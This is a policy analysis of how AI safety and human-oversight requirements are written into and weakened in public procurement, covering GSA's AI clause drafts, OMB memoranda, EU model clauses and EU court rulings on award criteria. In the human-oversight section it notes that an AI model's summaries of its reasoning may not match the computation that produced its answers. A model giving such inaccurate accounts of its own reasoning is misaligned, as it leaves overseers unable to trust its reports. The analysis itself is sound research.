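# What happens to AI safety requirements once they are written into government procurement

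## How a requirement gets into a public contract

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies under rules on competition and equal treatment. In *Buying green!* (2016), its handbook on environmental procurement, the European Commission put government purchasing at about 14% of the European Union's GDP, or €1.8 trillion a year, excluding utility companies. A buyer on that scale can influence a market, and governments have long used their contracts to pursue aims beyond the purchase itself, such as cleaner buses, recycled paper or better pay for cleaners. More recently, they have begun using contracts to pursue AI safety.

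Public contracts for AI mostly contain two sorts of demand. A safety requirement is a demand that someone test an AI system for specified harmful behaviour, or that the supplier prevent that behaviour. An oversight requirement is a demand that people can monitor, correct, override or stop the system. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of one part of the EU's AI Act, sets out oversight requirements for systems that the law classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. A supplier can build a stop button, but alertness depends at least as much on the buyer's own staff and how many cases they must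 handle each day as on the supplier.

For example, a city might want an AI assistant for its housing-benefit office, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The assistant would read each claim and recommend a decision, and a caseworker would decide. The city demands that (a) caseworkers be able to override the assistant, (b) the supplier disclose its test results, (c) the supplier promptly report serious incidents, and (d) the supplier retest the system before changing its underlying model.

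The city is invented, but purchases like this one are realistic. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, lists eligibility for social benefits among the decisions for which organisations increasingly rely on automation. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch claimed that councils' algorithms had secretly given fraud risk scores to 540,000 people before they could get housing benefit or council tax support, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils*. Local Government Lawyer also reported that the data protection regulator consulted suppliers and a sample of 11 councils and found no evidence of harm. The regulator understood that a person was meaningfully involved before any final decision. Many of the suppliers told it that their tools did not use AI or machine learning. So if a city's requirements cover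 only "AI", the winning firm may think they don't apply to its product.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system that recommends unemployment-benefit decisions to a case handler as high-risk, even though a human makes the decision. The housing-benefit assistant does much the same job. But the EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems of this kind apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until then, a European city that wants an override would be safer writing it into the contract.

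### From policy aim to signed contract

A city council may have a policy of using AI responsibly, but no firm can price a bid on that basis. Officials first have to draft a requirement that specifies what a supplier must build and what an evaluator should look for. They may talk to suppliers at this stage to learn what the market can deliver, as long as no firm gains an unfair advantage from the conversation.

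The city then publishes a tender, a competition in which suppliers bid to meet published requirements. The tender documents include a description of the system, the criteria for judging bids and the contract conditions. The text is hard to change after this point. Under EU rules, a buyer cannot use a contract clause to add a demand that materially alters what it advertised.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 allows a little more change. In its more flexible type of competition, a buyer may refine its criteria until it invites final bids, provided it announced this possibility. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* gives the example of a criterion advertised at 10% to 30% of the score, which the buyer could weight at 30% at first and 10% by the end. The same guidance says that adding or removing a pass/fail test at that stage is unlikely to be lawful. A pass/fail test is therefore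 safer from change than a weight once the buyer has published the tender documents.

Next the city checks whether each bidder is fit to do the work. Buyers in the EU must accept a firm's self-declaration that it complies as preliminary evidence, though they can ask for the supporting documents. Evaluators score the remaining bids, and the city awards the contract to the best one. According to the UK Civil Service's *Assessment summaries* guidance, British buyers must also send each bidder they assessed a summary of the assessment, and generally have to publish an award notice before they sign.

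The supplier then has to deliver what it promised. Follow-up covers the buyer's checks, its response to breaches and the record it leaves for other buyers. American federal agencies have a formal system for that record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the "Past Performance" of Federal Contractors* (February 2015), agencies generally had to rate contractors on work worth more than $150,000, at least once a year and again at completion. They stored these ratings, called past-performance scores, in a database for use in later awards.

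### The four places a requirement can sit

A technical specification is a mandatory description of what the city is buying. The city must reject a bid that does not meet it, however low the price, unless the tender allowed variants (alternative solutions). The specification must describe the product, not the firm's general conduct. It can prescribe a method or a result. In the European Commission's example of an office building, the buyer can specify a heating system in detail or ask for a constant 18 to 20°C and let bidders work out how. Demand (a) fits in the specification as a rule that a caseworker can reject or reverse any recommendation before it takes effect. Prescribing a result requires a way to measure it, though, and "effective human oversight" has no measure comparable to temperature.

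A selection criterion is a test of the supplier's capacity or record. The buyer applies it before comparing bids and excludes any firm that fails. British law calls these tests conditions of participation and limits them to legal and financial capacity and technical ability. American agencies ask whether a contractor is "responsible", which includes having a satisfactory performance record. The city might require experience of testing AI systems. It would then learn something about the firm but very little about the model on offer, because the firm's testers may not have tested that model.

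An award criterion is a published factor on which bids earn points, so a bidder who falls short on it may still win. The Commission suggests using award criteria for features whose cost or availability the buyer does not know, because the buyer can then weigh them against price. Buyers can also set a minimum in the specification and give extra points for exceeding it, as the public body in charge of a new school in Malta did for energy and water efficiency.

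A contract performance clause is a duty that the winning bidder must fulfil while the contract runs. It does little to help the buyer choose between bidders, although an EU buyer may exclude a firm that refuses to accept it. The buyer can enforce it by withholding payment, charging a penalty or ending the contract. The French city of Lens required 20% organic food in its school meals and set fines for a caterer that could not trace its products on request. Demands (c) and (d) belong mainly in performance clauses, because they concern events that have not yet happened when the city chooses its supplier.

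Demand (c) needs its own clause even where the law already covers incidents. The AI Act requires suppliers to report them to the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). A city that wants to hear promptly should write that into the contract, along with what counts as an incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A supplier and a claimant might well disagree, for example, about whether a month of wrongly refused rent support qualifies.

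A demand's effect depends on where the city puts it. If the specification requires the test results in demand (b), any bidder who won't hand them over is excluded. As a selection criterion, the demand becomes a question about whether the firm has run such tests before. As an award criterion, it earns points for bidders who share their results, but a bidder who withholds them can make up the loss on price. In a performance clause, the firm promises to disclose the results later, after the city has signed and perhaps moved its claims onto the system.

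The contract also needs to include the promises that earned the winning bidder points. The Commission advises buyers to write the performance levels the winner offered into the final terms. If the city doesn't, it may have given points for promises it cannot enforce.

### Weights, pass/fail tests and scoring rules

A criterion's weight is the share of the total score it can contribute. A high weight for quality can include only a small weight for environmental criteria. When Reading Borough Council in England tendered for a bus service in 2012, it gave 75% of the marks to quality and 25% to price, but emissions standards, environmental issues and innovation together made up 8.6% of the quality marks, or about 6.5 of every 100 marks overall. The winner did run its buses on biomethane, so a requirement with a small weight can still be met, but the result depends more on what else is in the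 bids.

A scoring rule is the formula that combines price and quality into one ranking. Suppose the city gives 40 points to price and 60 to quality, with 10 of the 60 for safety and oversight. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and a more expensive bid gets 40 times the ratio of the cheapest price to its own. Firm A bids €1 million and earns 2 of the 10 safety points. Firm B bids €1.2 million and earns all 10. They tie on everything else. B loses nearly 7 points on price and gains 8 on safety, so it wins by a little over a point. If the city instead gives safety 5 points and moves the other 5 to something on which the firms are equal, B's advantage on safety falls to 4 points and A wins, even though neither firm has changed its product or price.

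A pass/fail test rules out that trade, because A's discount cannot make up for a system that fails. Under section 23 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, buyers must state whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bid, so a British city has to decide in advance whether a requirement is mandatory. But a pass/fail test gives firms no reason to exceed the minimum. The city also has to know roughly what firms can already do. If it sets the standard too high, it may get no bids, and if every firm already meets the standard, the test has no effect.

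### Why environmental and social clauses are the natural comparison

An environmental clause is a requirement, in any part of a tender, that aims to reduce environmental harm. Using such clauses is called green public procurement. A social clause is the equivalent for pay, working conditions, jobs or community benefit. Both go through the same stages as an AI safety requirement. For instance, contracting rules on labels let an EU buyer refer to an eco-label in the specification, the award criteria or the performance clauses (Giosa, 2026). The European Commission's guide to social considerations (2010) likewise covers both the award and the performance of the contract.

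The underlying problem is similar too. A buyer cannot tell from a ream of paper how the mill treated its waste water, or from a clean floor what the cleaner earned. The supplier knows far more than the buyer, compliance costs the supplier money, and much of the harm from a shortfall falls on people outside the contract. The same is true of the housing-benefit assistant, where a bad recommendation harms the claimant.

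The comparison with paper is limited because a supplier can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight, whereas paper does not change after delivery. Service contracts are a closer comparison. For example, Tuscany's environmental protection agency required its cleaning contractor to report every six months on the volume of products it used, so that the agency could check that the volume was falling.

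### Three ways to fail

A requirement may be weakened in drafting, before any bidder reads it. Demand (d) is an example. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public buyers, require the system to be reassessed whenever the supplier "substantially" modifies it. The definition excludes changes that the supplier foresaw in its first assessment, and changes that affect neither compliance nor the system's purpose. The supplier also does the reassessment. Some limit is reasonable, since correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't require a full retest, but the city would get something narrower than the retesting it asked for before the model changes.

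The choice of template can also weaken a requirement. An earlier draft of the clauses had a demanding version and a light one, and in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the light one.

Other requirements survive drafting, but suppliers meet them only on paper, providing the right words or documents without changing the product. In green procurement, a version of this is called greenwash, and the European Commission warns of suppliers who exaggerate a product's energy efficiency or advertise a minor environmental advantage. An AI bidder could similarly answer demand (b) with accurate results from tests unrelated to benefit claims, or demand (a) with an override that takes a caseworker eleven screens to reach.

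Finally, a requirement can be well drafted and honestly accepted but never checked. The Commission thinks environmental clauses work only if the buyer monitors them, by asking the supplier for evidence, making spot checks or hiring a third party. It prefers a few indicators that staff can enforce to a long list that they cannot. Yet at the award stage EU law requires buyers to verify bidders' claims "in case of doubt", which the Commission takes to mean that they need not always do so. During the contract, demand (c) is the hardest of the four to police. If no incident notices arrive, the city cannot tell whether nothing went wrong or nobody reported it. Reading the system's logs would help, but the Commission's model clauses make real-time access to them optional.

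## What AI procurement rules and clauses ask for

Official texts contain three kinds of requirement for AI suppliers. A supplier may have to provide documents, such as test reports, incident notices or a system card (a developer's account of what a model can do and how the developer tested it). It may have to follow a process, such as monitoring the system or vetting its subcontractors. Or it may have to achieve a result, meaning that the system must behave in a certain way. For example, a city could require its housing-benefit assistant to recommend the right decision on at least 98% of a sample of past claims. A buyer can easily see whether a document has arrived, but it has to look inside the supplier's business to check a process and test the system against an agreed standard to check a result.

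In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for the US federal government, published three versions of a standard AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, within seven months. Together they provide an unusually detailed record of how AI procurement requirements change.

### The American clause and its three versions

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, long-term contracts through which agencies order commercial goods and services. According to the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, industry attacked the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited licence it gave the government, and GSA's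 informal way of making the rule. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a think tank, argued in a filing of the same title as the clause that the draft would undermine its own objectives.

GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June and received more than 75 comments on it by August. It issued the final text at the end of September in memo RGO-2026-01. The memo made the clause a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its standing regulations before it finishes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, who award and manage federal contracts, could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, according to K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). In the memo's January edition, *RGO-2026-01* (2026), GSA had encouraged people to use AI tools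 to compare its old and new rules.

The largest change narrowed the range of purchases the clause covers. The March draft applied to contracts for any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". From June, the clause applied only when a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, processed government data. GSA also renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The final version covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and excludes AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business.

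Contractors fairly complained that the March draft could have covered almost any firm whose staff used an AI tool. But when GSA narrowed the clause to LLMs, it also excluded a kind of system that matters a great deal for oversight. For example, a tool that uses an ordinary statistical model to rank benefit claims by fraud risk could fall under the March draft but not under the final clause.

The table follows the main demands through the three versions. The March column comes from GSA's draft. The June column relies mainly on Pullin and colleagues and on wording quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition represents firms that sell commercial products to the government. The final column draws on Will's reporting and the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.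 "None reported" means that Will's account of the final text mentions no change.

| Demand | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A means to oversee, intervene and trace; summaries of intermediate steps | Same core duty, with an auditable record | None reported | Kept in June |
| Limits on suppliers' own safety restrictions | No refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies"; licence for any lawful government purpose | Both provisions gone; licence covers only the contract's purposes | None reported | Dropped |
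| "Unbiased AI principles" | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Contractor must ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy; list of principles gone | Tightened, then softened |
| 72-hour notice of security incidents | Confirmed or suspected incidents | "Any incident" | None reported | Kept in June |
| 72-hour notice of breaches of the clause | No such duty | Any known breach | Material violations only | Added, then narrowed |
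| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider in the chain | Separate terms for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors doing AI work on government data | Narrowed |
| Documents on request | Existing documents that show compliance | Exception for trade secrets | Still covers tests for "unbiased AI principles" | Kept, with an exception added in June |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but GSA must reveal benchmarks when it penalises a supplier for bias | Testing right remains; suspension at any time | Kept |

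### Human oversight

The March draft required contractors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps, searched for information or acted as an agent had to summarise the steps it took, explain why it had sent a request to one model instead of another, and provide direct links to its sources with relevant excerpts. In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker could then see which regulation the assistant relied on and open it.

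This is a fairly demanding product feature, but the clause doesn't require anyone to use it. A contractor can comply fully even if the agency approves every recommendation without reading it. The summaries may also be inaccurate, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer, and the March wording didn't require anyone to check them. The links to sources are more useful because a caseworker can check them without trusting the model.

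GSA kept the duty in June. Alston & Bird, a law firm, summarised the public comments and listed human oversight and incident reporting together as one of six main topics. The Coalition objected that many contractors only resell or integrate another company's model and cannot force that company to disclose intermediate steps. The objection has some merit under contract law, but if the government accepted it entirely, it would be unable to trace systems it bought from anyone other than the developer.

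### Suppliers' own safety restrictions

AI developers limit what customers can do with their models, partly by training the models to decline certain requests and partly through filters and usage policies. The March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce output because of a supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The ban would therefore have applied mainly to filters and policies, which a supplier can switch off fairly easily, and hardly at all to refusals trained into the model.

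There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Police analysts working on child abuse cases need tools that will process the material, and a private firm can rewrite its usage policy at any time. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea for a model that makes mistakes, and the developer often knows more about those mistakes than the agency does. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over much the same question in 2026.

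GSA removed both provisions in June. Pullin and colleagues had called them among the most significant concerns for contractors whose AI platforms had built-in guardrails. The June licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, but Will's account gives no sign that the ban on refusals returned.

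The March draft also required contractors to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails, and GSA kept this duty in the final text. Industry's objections here were probably good for safety overall, because they removed a rule against guardrails and left the notice requirement in place.

### Truthfulness and neutrality

An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft contained two such principles. The system had to be truthful when users asked for facts or analysis, and it had to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas". The draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of these dogmas. Contractors had to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. In June GSA deleted the example and the words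 "commercial efforts", so contractors simply had to ensure compliance.

The Coalition replied that no available LLM can guarantee truthful answers, because factual errors are an inherent limitation of the technology. Yet a contractor could lose the contract for cause and owe the costs of removing the system. The Coalition proposed requiring "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. It also wanted GSA to replace the neutrality wording with objective, testable criteria or a reference to an established evaluation framework. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that civil-liberties groups objected to the same provisions for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other organisations listed the principles among their key concerns in a joint letter.

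In the final version, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA dropped the list of principles and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. An agency spokesperson said the revisions would clarify duties and improve "commercial workability". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change, saying the original requirement had been unworkable both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the remaining wording to press vendors politically, but that the final version was better balanced than the first. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was less comfortable because the government still reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological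 content", a phrase she could not define.

GSA was right to drop a guarantee that no supplier could honour. But the replacement clause requires only effort, so a contractor whose system gives wrong answers does not necessarily breach it. GSA could have kept a required result by setting a maximum error rate on an agreed set of questions, which would have allowed some mistakes but not an unlimited number. The Coalition proposed something roughly similar when it asked for testable criteria, but GSA accepted only the weaker half of its proposal.

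The executive order also limits the effect of the change. Agencies must still follow the order, and suppliers must still explain, on request, how they test for compliance with "unbiased AI principles" that the clause no longer lists.

### Two different 72-hour notices

The March draft of the clause required a contractor to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it was resolved, and preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. But GSA took its definition of "incident" from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which concerns cybersecurity. If the housing-benefit assistant wrongly recommended refusing a hundred claims, a supplier could plausibly argue that no reportable incident had occurred, because nobody had attacked the system or exposed any data.

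In June, GSA replaced "any confirmed or suspected incident" with "any incident", which may give suppliers slightly more time to investigate before the reporting deadline starts to run. The Coalition complained that the reporting duty duplicated existing cybersecurity rules. It also noted that GSA had not defined an AI-specific incident, and asked for a definition with criteria suited to the risks of LLMs. The contractors mainly wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork, but a buyer who wanted reports of harmful recommendations would need the same definition.

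The June draft added a separate duty to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours. The Coalition argued that this would flood contracting officers with notices of trivial procedural lapses, and asked GSA to delete the duty or limit it to risks to government data. GSA instead limited it to material violations. This seems sensible, since an official who receives dozens of harmless notices a week may stop reading them. But the supplier makes the first judgment about which violations are material, and it has an obvious interest in reporting fewer of them.

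### Who in the supply chain has to comply

Few firms that sell AI to governments build the underlying model. A flow-down term, which the main contractor must impose on its subcontractors, is meant to pass a duty to the company that can fulfil it. The March draft went further by making the main contractor responsible for every company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would be vouching for its upstream AI provider's compliance with the entire clause.

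GSA's June draft divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with separate terms for each. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the comments that followed. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes AI models, said the terms would put duties on publishers of open models who might never receive government data. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Both objections had merit, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been responsible for the model's behaviour.

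The final clause's terms flow down from the main contractor to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data, but the main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. GSA reduced the main contractor's duty to vet those subcontractors to "best efforts". Main contractors also do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights. This exemption does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, although PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had asked GSA to address flow-down terms that it considered unworkable for those developers.

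According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor can show compliance through its flow-down terms, attestations from subcontractors and records of its own due diligence, all of which are documents. An attestation is a self-declaration, so a small reseller could meet a large part of its duty by filing one from its AI provider, without either company having tested anything.

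### Documents, tests and model changes

In March, GSA asked contractors to supply, on request, "existing commercial documentation" that showed compliance, including system cards, testing methods, known biases and limitations, and information about how the system makes decisions. Limiting the request to existing documents keeps costs down, but a supplier who never ran a particular test has nothing to hand over and no clear duty to run it. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

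The government's right to run its own tests proved more durable. All three versions let it run automated assessments of the system, and the March draft required contractors to provide the tools. The assessments may cover bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors that the government chooses. GSA did not have to reveal its benchmarks, which kept suppliers from tuning a model to the test but left them unsure what standard they had to meet. Under the June compromise, GSA must disclose a benchmark when it cites bias as the reason for acting against a supplier.

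The government's remedies became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The March draft allowed the government to suspend a system until the supplier fixed its performance, and made the supplier pay reasonable decommissioning costs if it lost the contract for breaching the bias principles. In June GSA promised to cap those costs and to give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The final text caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, but lets the government suspend use of the LLM "at any time", as Will reported. Suspension is probably the more useful power for safety, because an official can use it on the day a problem appears. It becomes less useful once an agency has moved its work onto the system and cannot easily go back.

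GSA also set terms for model changes. Under the March draft, contractors had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a replacement model while the old one was still running, for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The June draft required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause as a pattern for private buyers, notes that the final version still combines notice with access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. In the housing-benefit office, staff could run last month's claims through both models and compare the recommendations. A separate seven-day deadline for reporting weakened guardrails starts only when the supplier identifies the change, so caseworkers may already be using the altered system when the notice arrives.

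### The White House memoranda

GSA's clause is subordinate to instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which issues numbered memoranda on how agencies should buy AI. The Biden administration's M-24-18, issued in autumn 2024, focused on AI that could affect people's rights or safety. It pushed agencies to obtain documentation and testing, and to have vendors report serious AI incidents and malfunctions. A series of wrong benefit recommendations could count as a malfunction under the memo, though it might not count as an incident under the GSA clause.

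The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-22, which gives more weight to competition, American-made AI and performance tracking. It also tells agencies to communicate "clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for vendors to offer advanced AI. The Coalition quoted this line to GSA when it complained that the clause was vague. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to assess the impact of their riskier uses of AI, and the March draft obliged contractors to supply the information for that assessment.

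The December 2025 memo M-26-04 implements the executive order on unbiased AI. For an ordinary LLM purchase, it tells agencies to obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a channel for feedback. Large developers already publish most of this. Agencies may ask for more, including evaluation results, but an agency that obtains only the basic items could buy a model without seeing how it performs on the agency's own work.

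### European and Australian templates

The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI mostly turn duties from the AI Act into contract terms. The supplier must manage risks, write technical documentation, keep logs, design the system for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The clauses are voluntary, and they have annexes for the details of each purchase. A city that knows how many wrong recommendations it can tolerate could write that number in an annex and get a requirement it can test. The general wording requires only appropriate accuracy, which the supplier will probably interpret in its own favor.

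Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses, and it distinguishes suppliers that use AI while providing a service from those that build an AI system for the government. A consultancy that drafts a policy report with a chatbot is in the first group, and the clauses address disclosure and record-keeping for such work. GSA's final clause generally does not cover this kind of internal use. Under the Australian approach, the buyer can ask how the consultants checked the chatbot's output, though it may receive only a written answer.

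### Which kind of demand dominates

These texts mostly require documents, followed by processes. Most of the basic package in M-26-04 consists of documents. The European clauses rely more on processes, such as risk management, but the buyer mainly sees those processes through the supplier's paperwork. The many numbers in GSA's March draft are all deadlines or retention periods: 72 hours for an incident, seven days for weakened guardrails, 15 or 30 days for trying out a new model, and 90 days for keeping logs. The draft contains no figure for accuracy, error rates or how often a person must be able to overrule the system.

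GSA did demand firm results in one area, the treatment of government data. Contractors must not train their models on it for other customers, must keep it apart from other clients' data, and must delete it when the contract ends. The June revision kept these duties, and Anex-Ries praised the final text as a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. Technology suppliers have long accepted terms like these, but there is no equally settled way to specify how truthful a chatbot must be. Even so, the March draft relied on the contractor's written certificate as evidence of deletion.

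The documents are still useful. A system card can show an alert buyer that the developer never tested the model in Spanish, and a missing incident notice can give an agency grounds to act once it learns of the incident from someone else. Requiring processes also makes sense where the harm is too rare for a short test to find. But both depend on a reader who knows what to look for, and the memoranda and clauses give much less guidance on where agencies will find such staff. Under GSA's final clause, the step most likely to expose a badly behaved system is the government's own testing, which the clause allows but does not require.

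## What courts allow buyers to score

An agency that tests an AI system before buying it can also use the results to choose between bidders. It may want to award points for a developer's wider safety policies as well, but the law treats those policies very differently from test results. Losing bidders challenge how buyers award points because points can decide who wins a contract. The EU's highest court has set the limits on scoring in disputes over buses, electricity and coffee machines.

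### Low-emission buses in Helsinki

In 1997 the city of Helsinki invited bids to run some of its bus routes. For the lot that covered route 62, the cheapest bid earned 86 points for price, and the quality of the buses could add up to 10 more, including extra points for low nitrogen oxide emissions and external noise below 77 decibels. The city's own operator, HKL, won with 92.69 points. A private competitor, later renamed Concordia, offered the lowest price and came second with 88.56. HKL scored only a quarter of a point less on price, and both bidders earned the same for their certified quality and environmental programmes, so HKL won because its buses scored higher.

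Concordia argued that a buyer could score only economic factors, and that these criteria favoured HKL. It said that Finland had only one filling station for natural-gas vehicles, which could serve about 15 buses, and that HKL had just ordered 11.

In *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a buyer may score environmental qualities if the criteria relate to the subject matter of the contract (the thing being bought), do not give the buyer unrestricted freedom of choice, appear in the tender documents, and respect the basic principles of EU law, especially non-discrimination. The European Commission had argued that each criterion must also bring the buyer a direct economic advantage, but the Court did not adopt that condition.

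The Court also accepted the criteria even though few firms could earn the points, because they were objective and applied to every bid. Concordia had itself won another route whose tender required gas-powered buses. By the same reasoning, an AI supplier could not overturn a published safety test merely because most of the market fails it. The Court based its conclusion on the facts of the case, though, so a city that wrote a test around one favoured product would still be taking a legal risk.

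### Renewable electricity in Carinthia

The judgment in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), reprinted in Gjørtler's *Public Procurement*, matters more for AI because the buyer could not check what the bidders told it. The Austrian federal administration wanted electricity for its offices in Carinthia, and it gave price 55% of the score and renewable energy 45%. The offices used about 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year. A bidder had to show that it could supply at least that much renewable electricity, and it earned points for any further amount it could supply to customers in general. The winning group, KELAG, listed 3,406 gigawatt-hours, about 150 times what the offices needed.

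The Court accepted the 45% weight. It also held that a criterion is not unlawful just because it "does not necessarily serve to achieve the objective pursued". The Austrian criterion might have added no renewable electricity to the grid, but that alone would not have made it illegal. A court is therefore unlikely to object to a city awarding points for an AI test just because the test is useless.

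The criterion failed partly because the buyer admitted that it could not technically check where its electricity came from, and it had not asked bidders for proof of their supply contracts. The Court held that a buyer who neither intends to verify bidders' claims nor is able to do so breaches the principle of equal treatment. Without verification, a bidder who exaggerates could beat one who reports honestly. The Court rejected the criterion even though the contract let the buyer terminate and claim punitive damages if the winner broke its promise on renewable supply.

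The Court also found no link to the subject matter of the contract, because the points depended on electricity that bidders supplied to other customers. This gave large producers an advantage over a smaller firm that could fully meet the offices' needs. The Commission suggested that the buyer could instead have asked for a modest reserve, such as 10% above its annual consumption.

The Court also ruled that a buyer must cancel the whole tender if a review body annuls one of its award criteria. A city that scores AI safety therefore risks losing months of work over a badly drafted criterion worth only a few points. This probably leads cautious officials to leave out safety criteria they could have defended.

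### Fair-trade coffee in North Holland

In 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids for coffee machines and their supplies, a contract worth an estimated €760,000. The province required coffee and tea with the EKO label for organic products and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade. Bidders could earn up to 15 points for offering sugar, milk and other ingredients with those labels. They also had to meet "the criteria of sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business" and explain how they did so, or be excluded.

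The Commission took the Netherlands to court, arguing among other things that the labels concerned the bidders' general policy and not the products. In *Commission v Netherlands* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union (the same court under a newer name) disagreed. It held that the points applied only to the ingredients the winner would supply under this contract, and that a criterion need not concern a product's physical substance. A buyer can therefore give points for how the importer paid the growers of fair-trade sugar, even if that sugar is chemically identical to other sugar.

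The province lost on the labels anyway, because it had named them without listing the standards behind them or accepting other proof that a product met those standards. It had told a bidder during the competition that it would accept equivalent labels, but the Court held that this answer could not change the published terms. The EU relaxed the rule in its 2014 procurement directive, which lets a buyer ask for a particular label if, among other conditions, the label's requirements relate to the purchase and are set by an independent third party. An AI safety label that a developer controlled would not qualify.

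The Court rejected the demand for "socially responsible business". It treated the demand as a test of the bidders' professional ability, because the province had listed it beside turnover and experience and had not tied it to the coffee contract. EU law limited such tests to a closed list of factors, which did not include general social responsibility. The wording was also too vague for bidders to know what information the province wanted. Many AI tenders could easily contain a similar question, such as "Describe your company's approach to responsible AI."

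### The link to the subject matter

*Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) turned much of this case law into general rules. Under Article 67, an award criterion relates to the contract's subject matter if it concerns the goods, works or services "in any respect and at any stage of their life cycle". The criterion can therefore cover the specific process of producing or providing them, even if that process leaves no trace in the product.

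Recital 97, in the directive's preamble, limits the criteria buyers can use. The required link to the subject matter excludes "criteria and conditions relating to general corporate policy", and a buyer should not require bidders to have a particular social or environmental responsibility policy. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one closely matches the coffee judgment. The German Bundestag's research service made the same distinction in a 2007 paper on green electricity. A buyer could refuse electricity from nuclear plants but could not refuse to deal with companies that produce nuclear power.

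Article 67 also requires a buyer to publish its criteria with specifications that let it check bidders' information effectively. The buyer need not audit every claim, but it may not score one that it has no means of auditing.

Under the rules on staff, a characteristic of a company can become a characteristic of the contract. A buyer may score the qualifications and experience of the people assigned to the work if these significantly affect its quality. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council added that the buyer should use the contract to ensure that those people do the work, and that the supplier can replace them only with the buyer's consent and with equally good staff.

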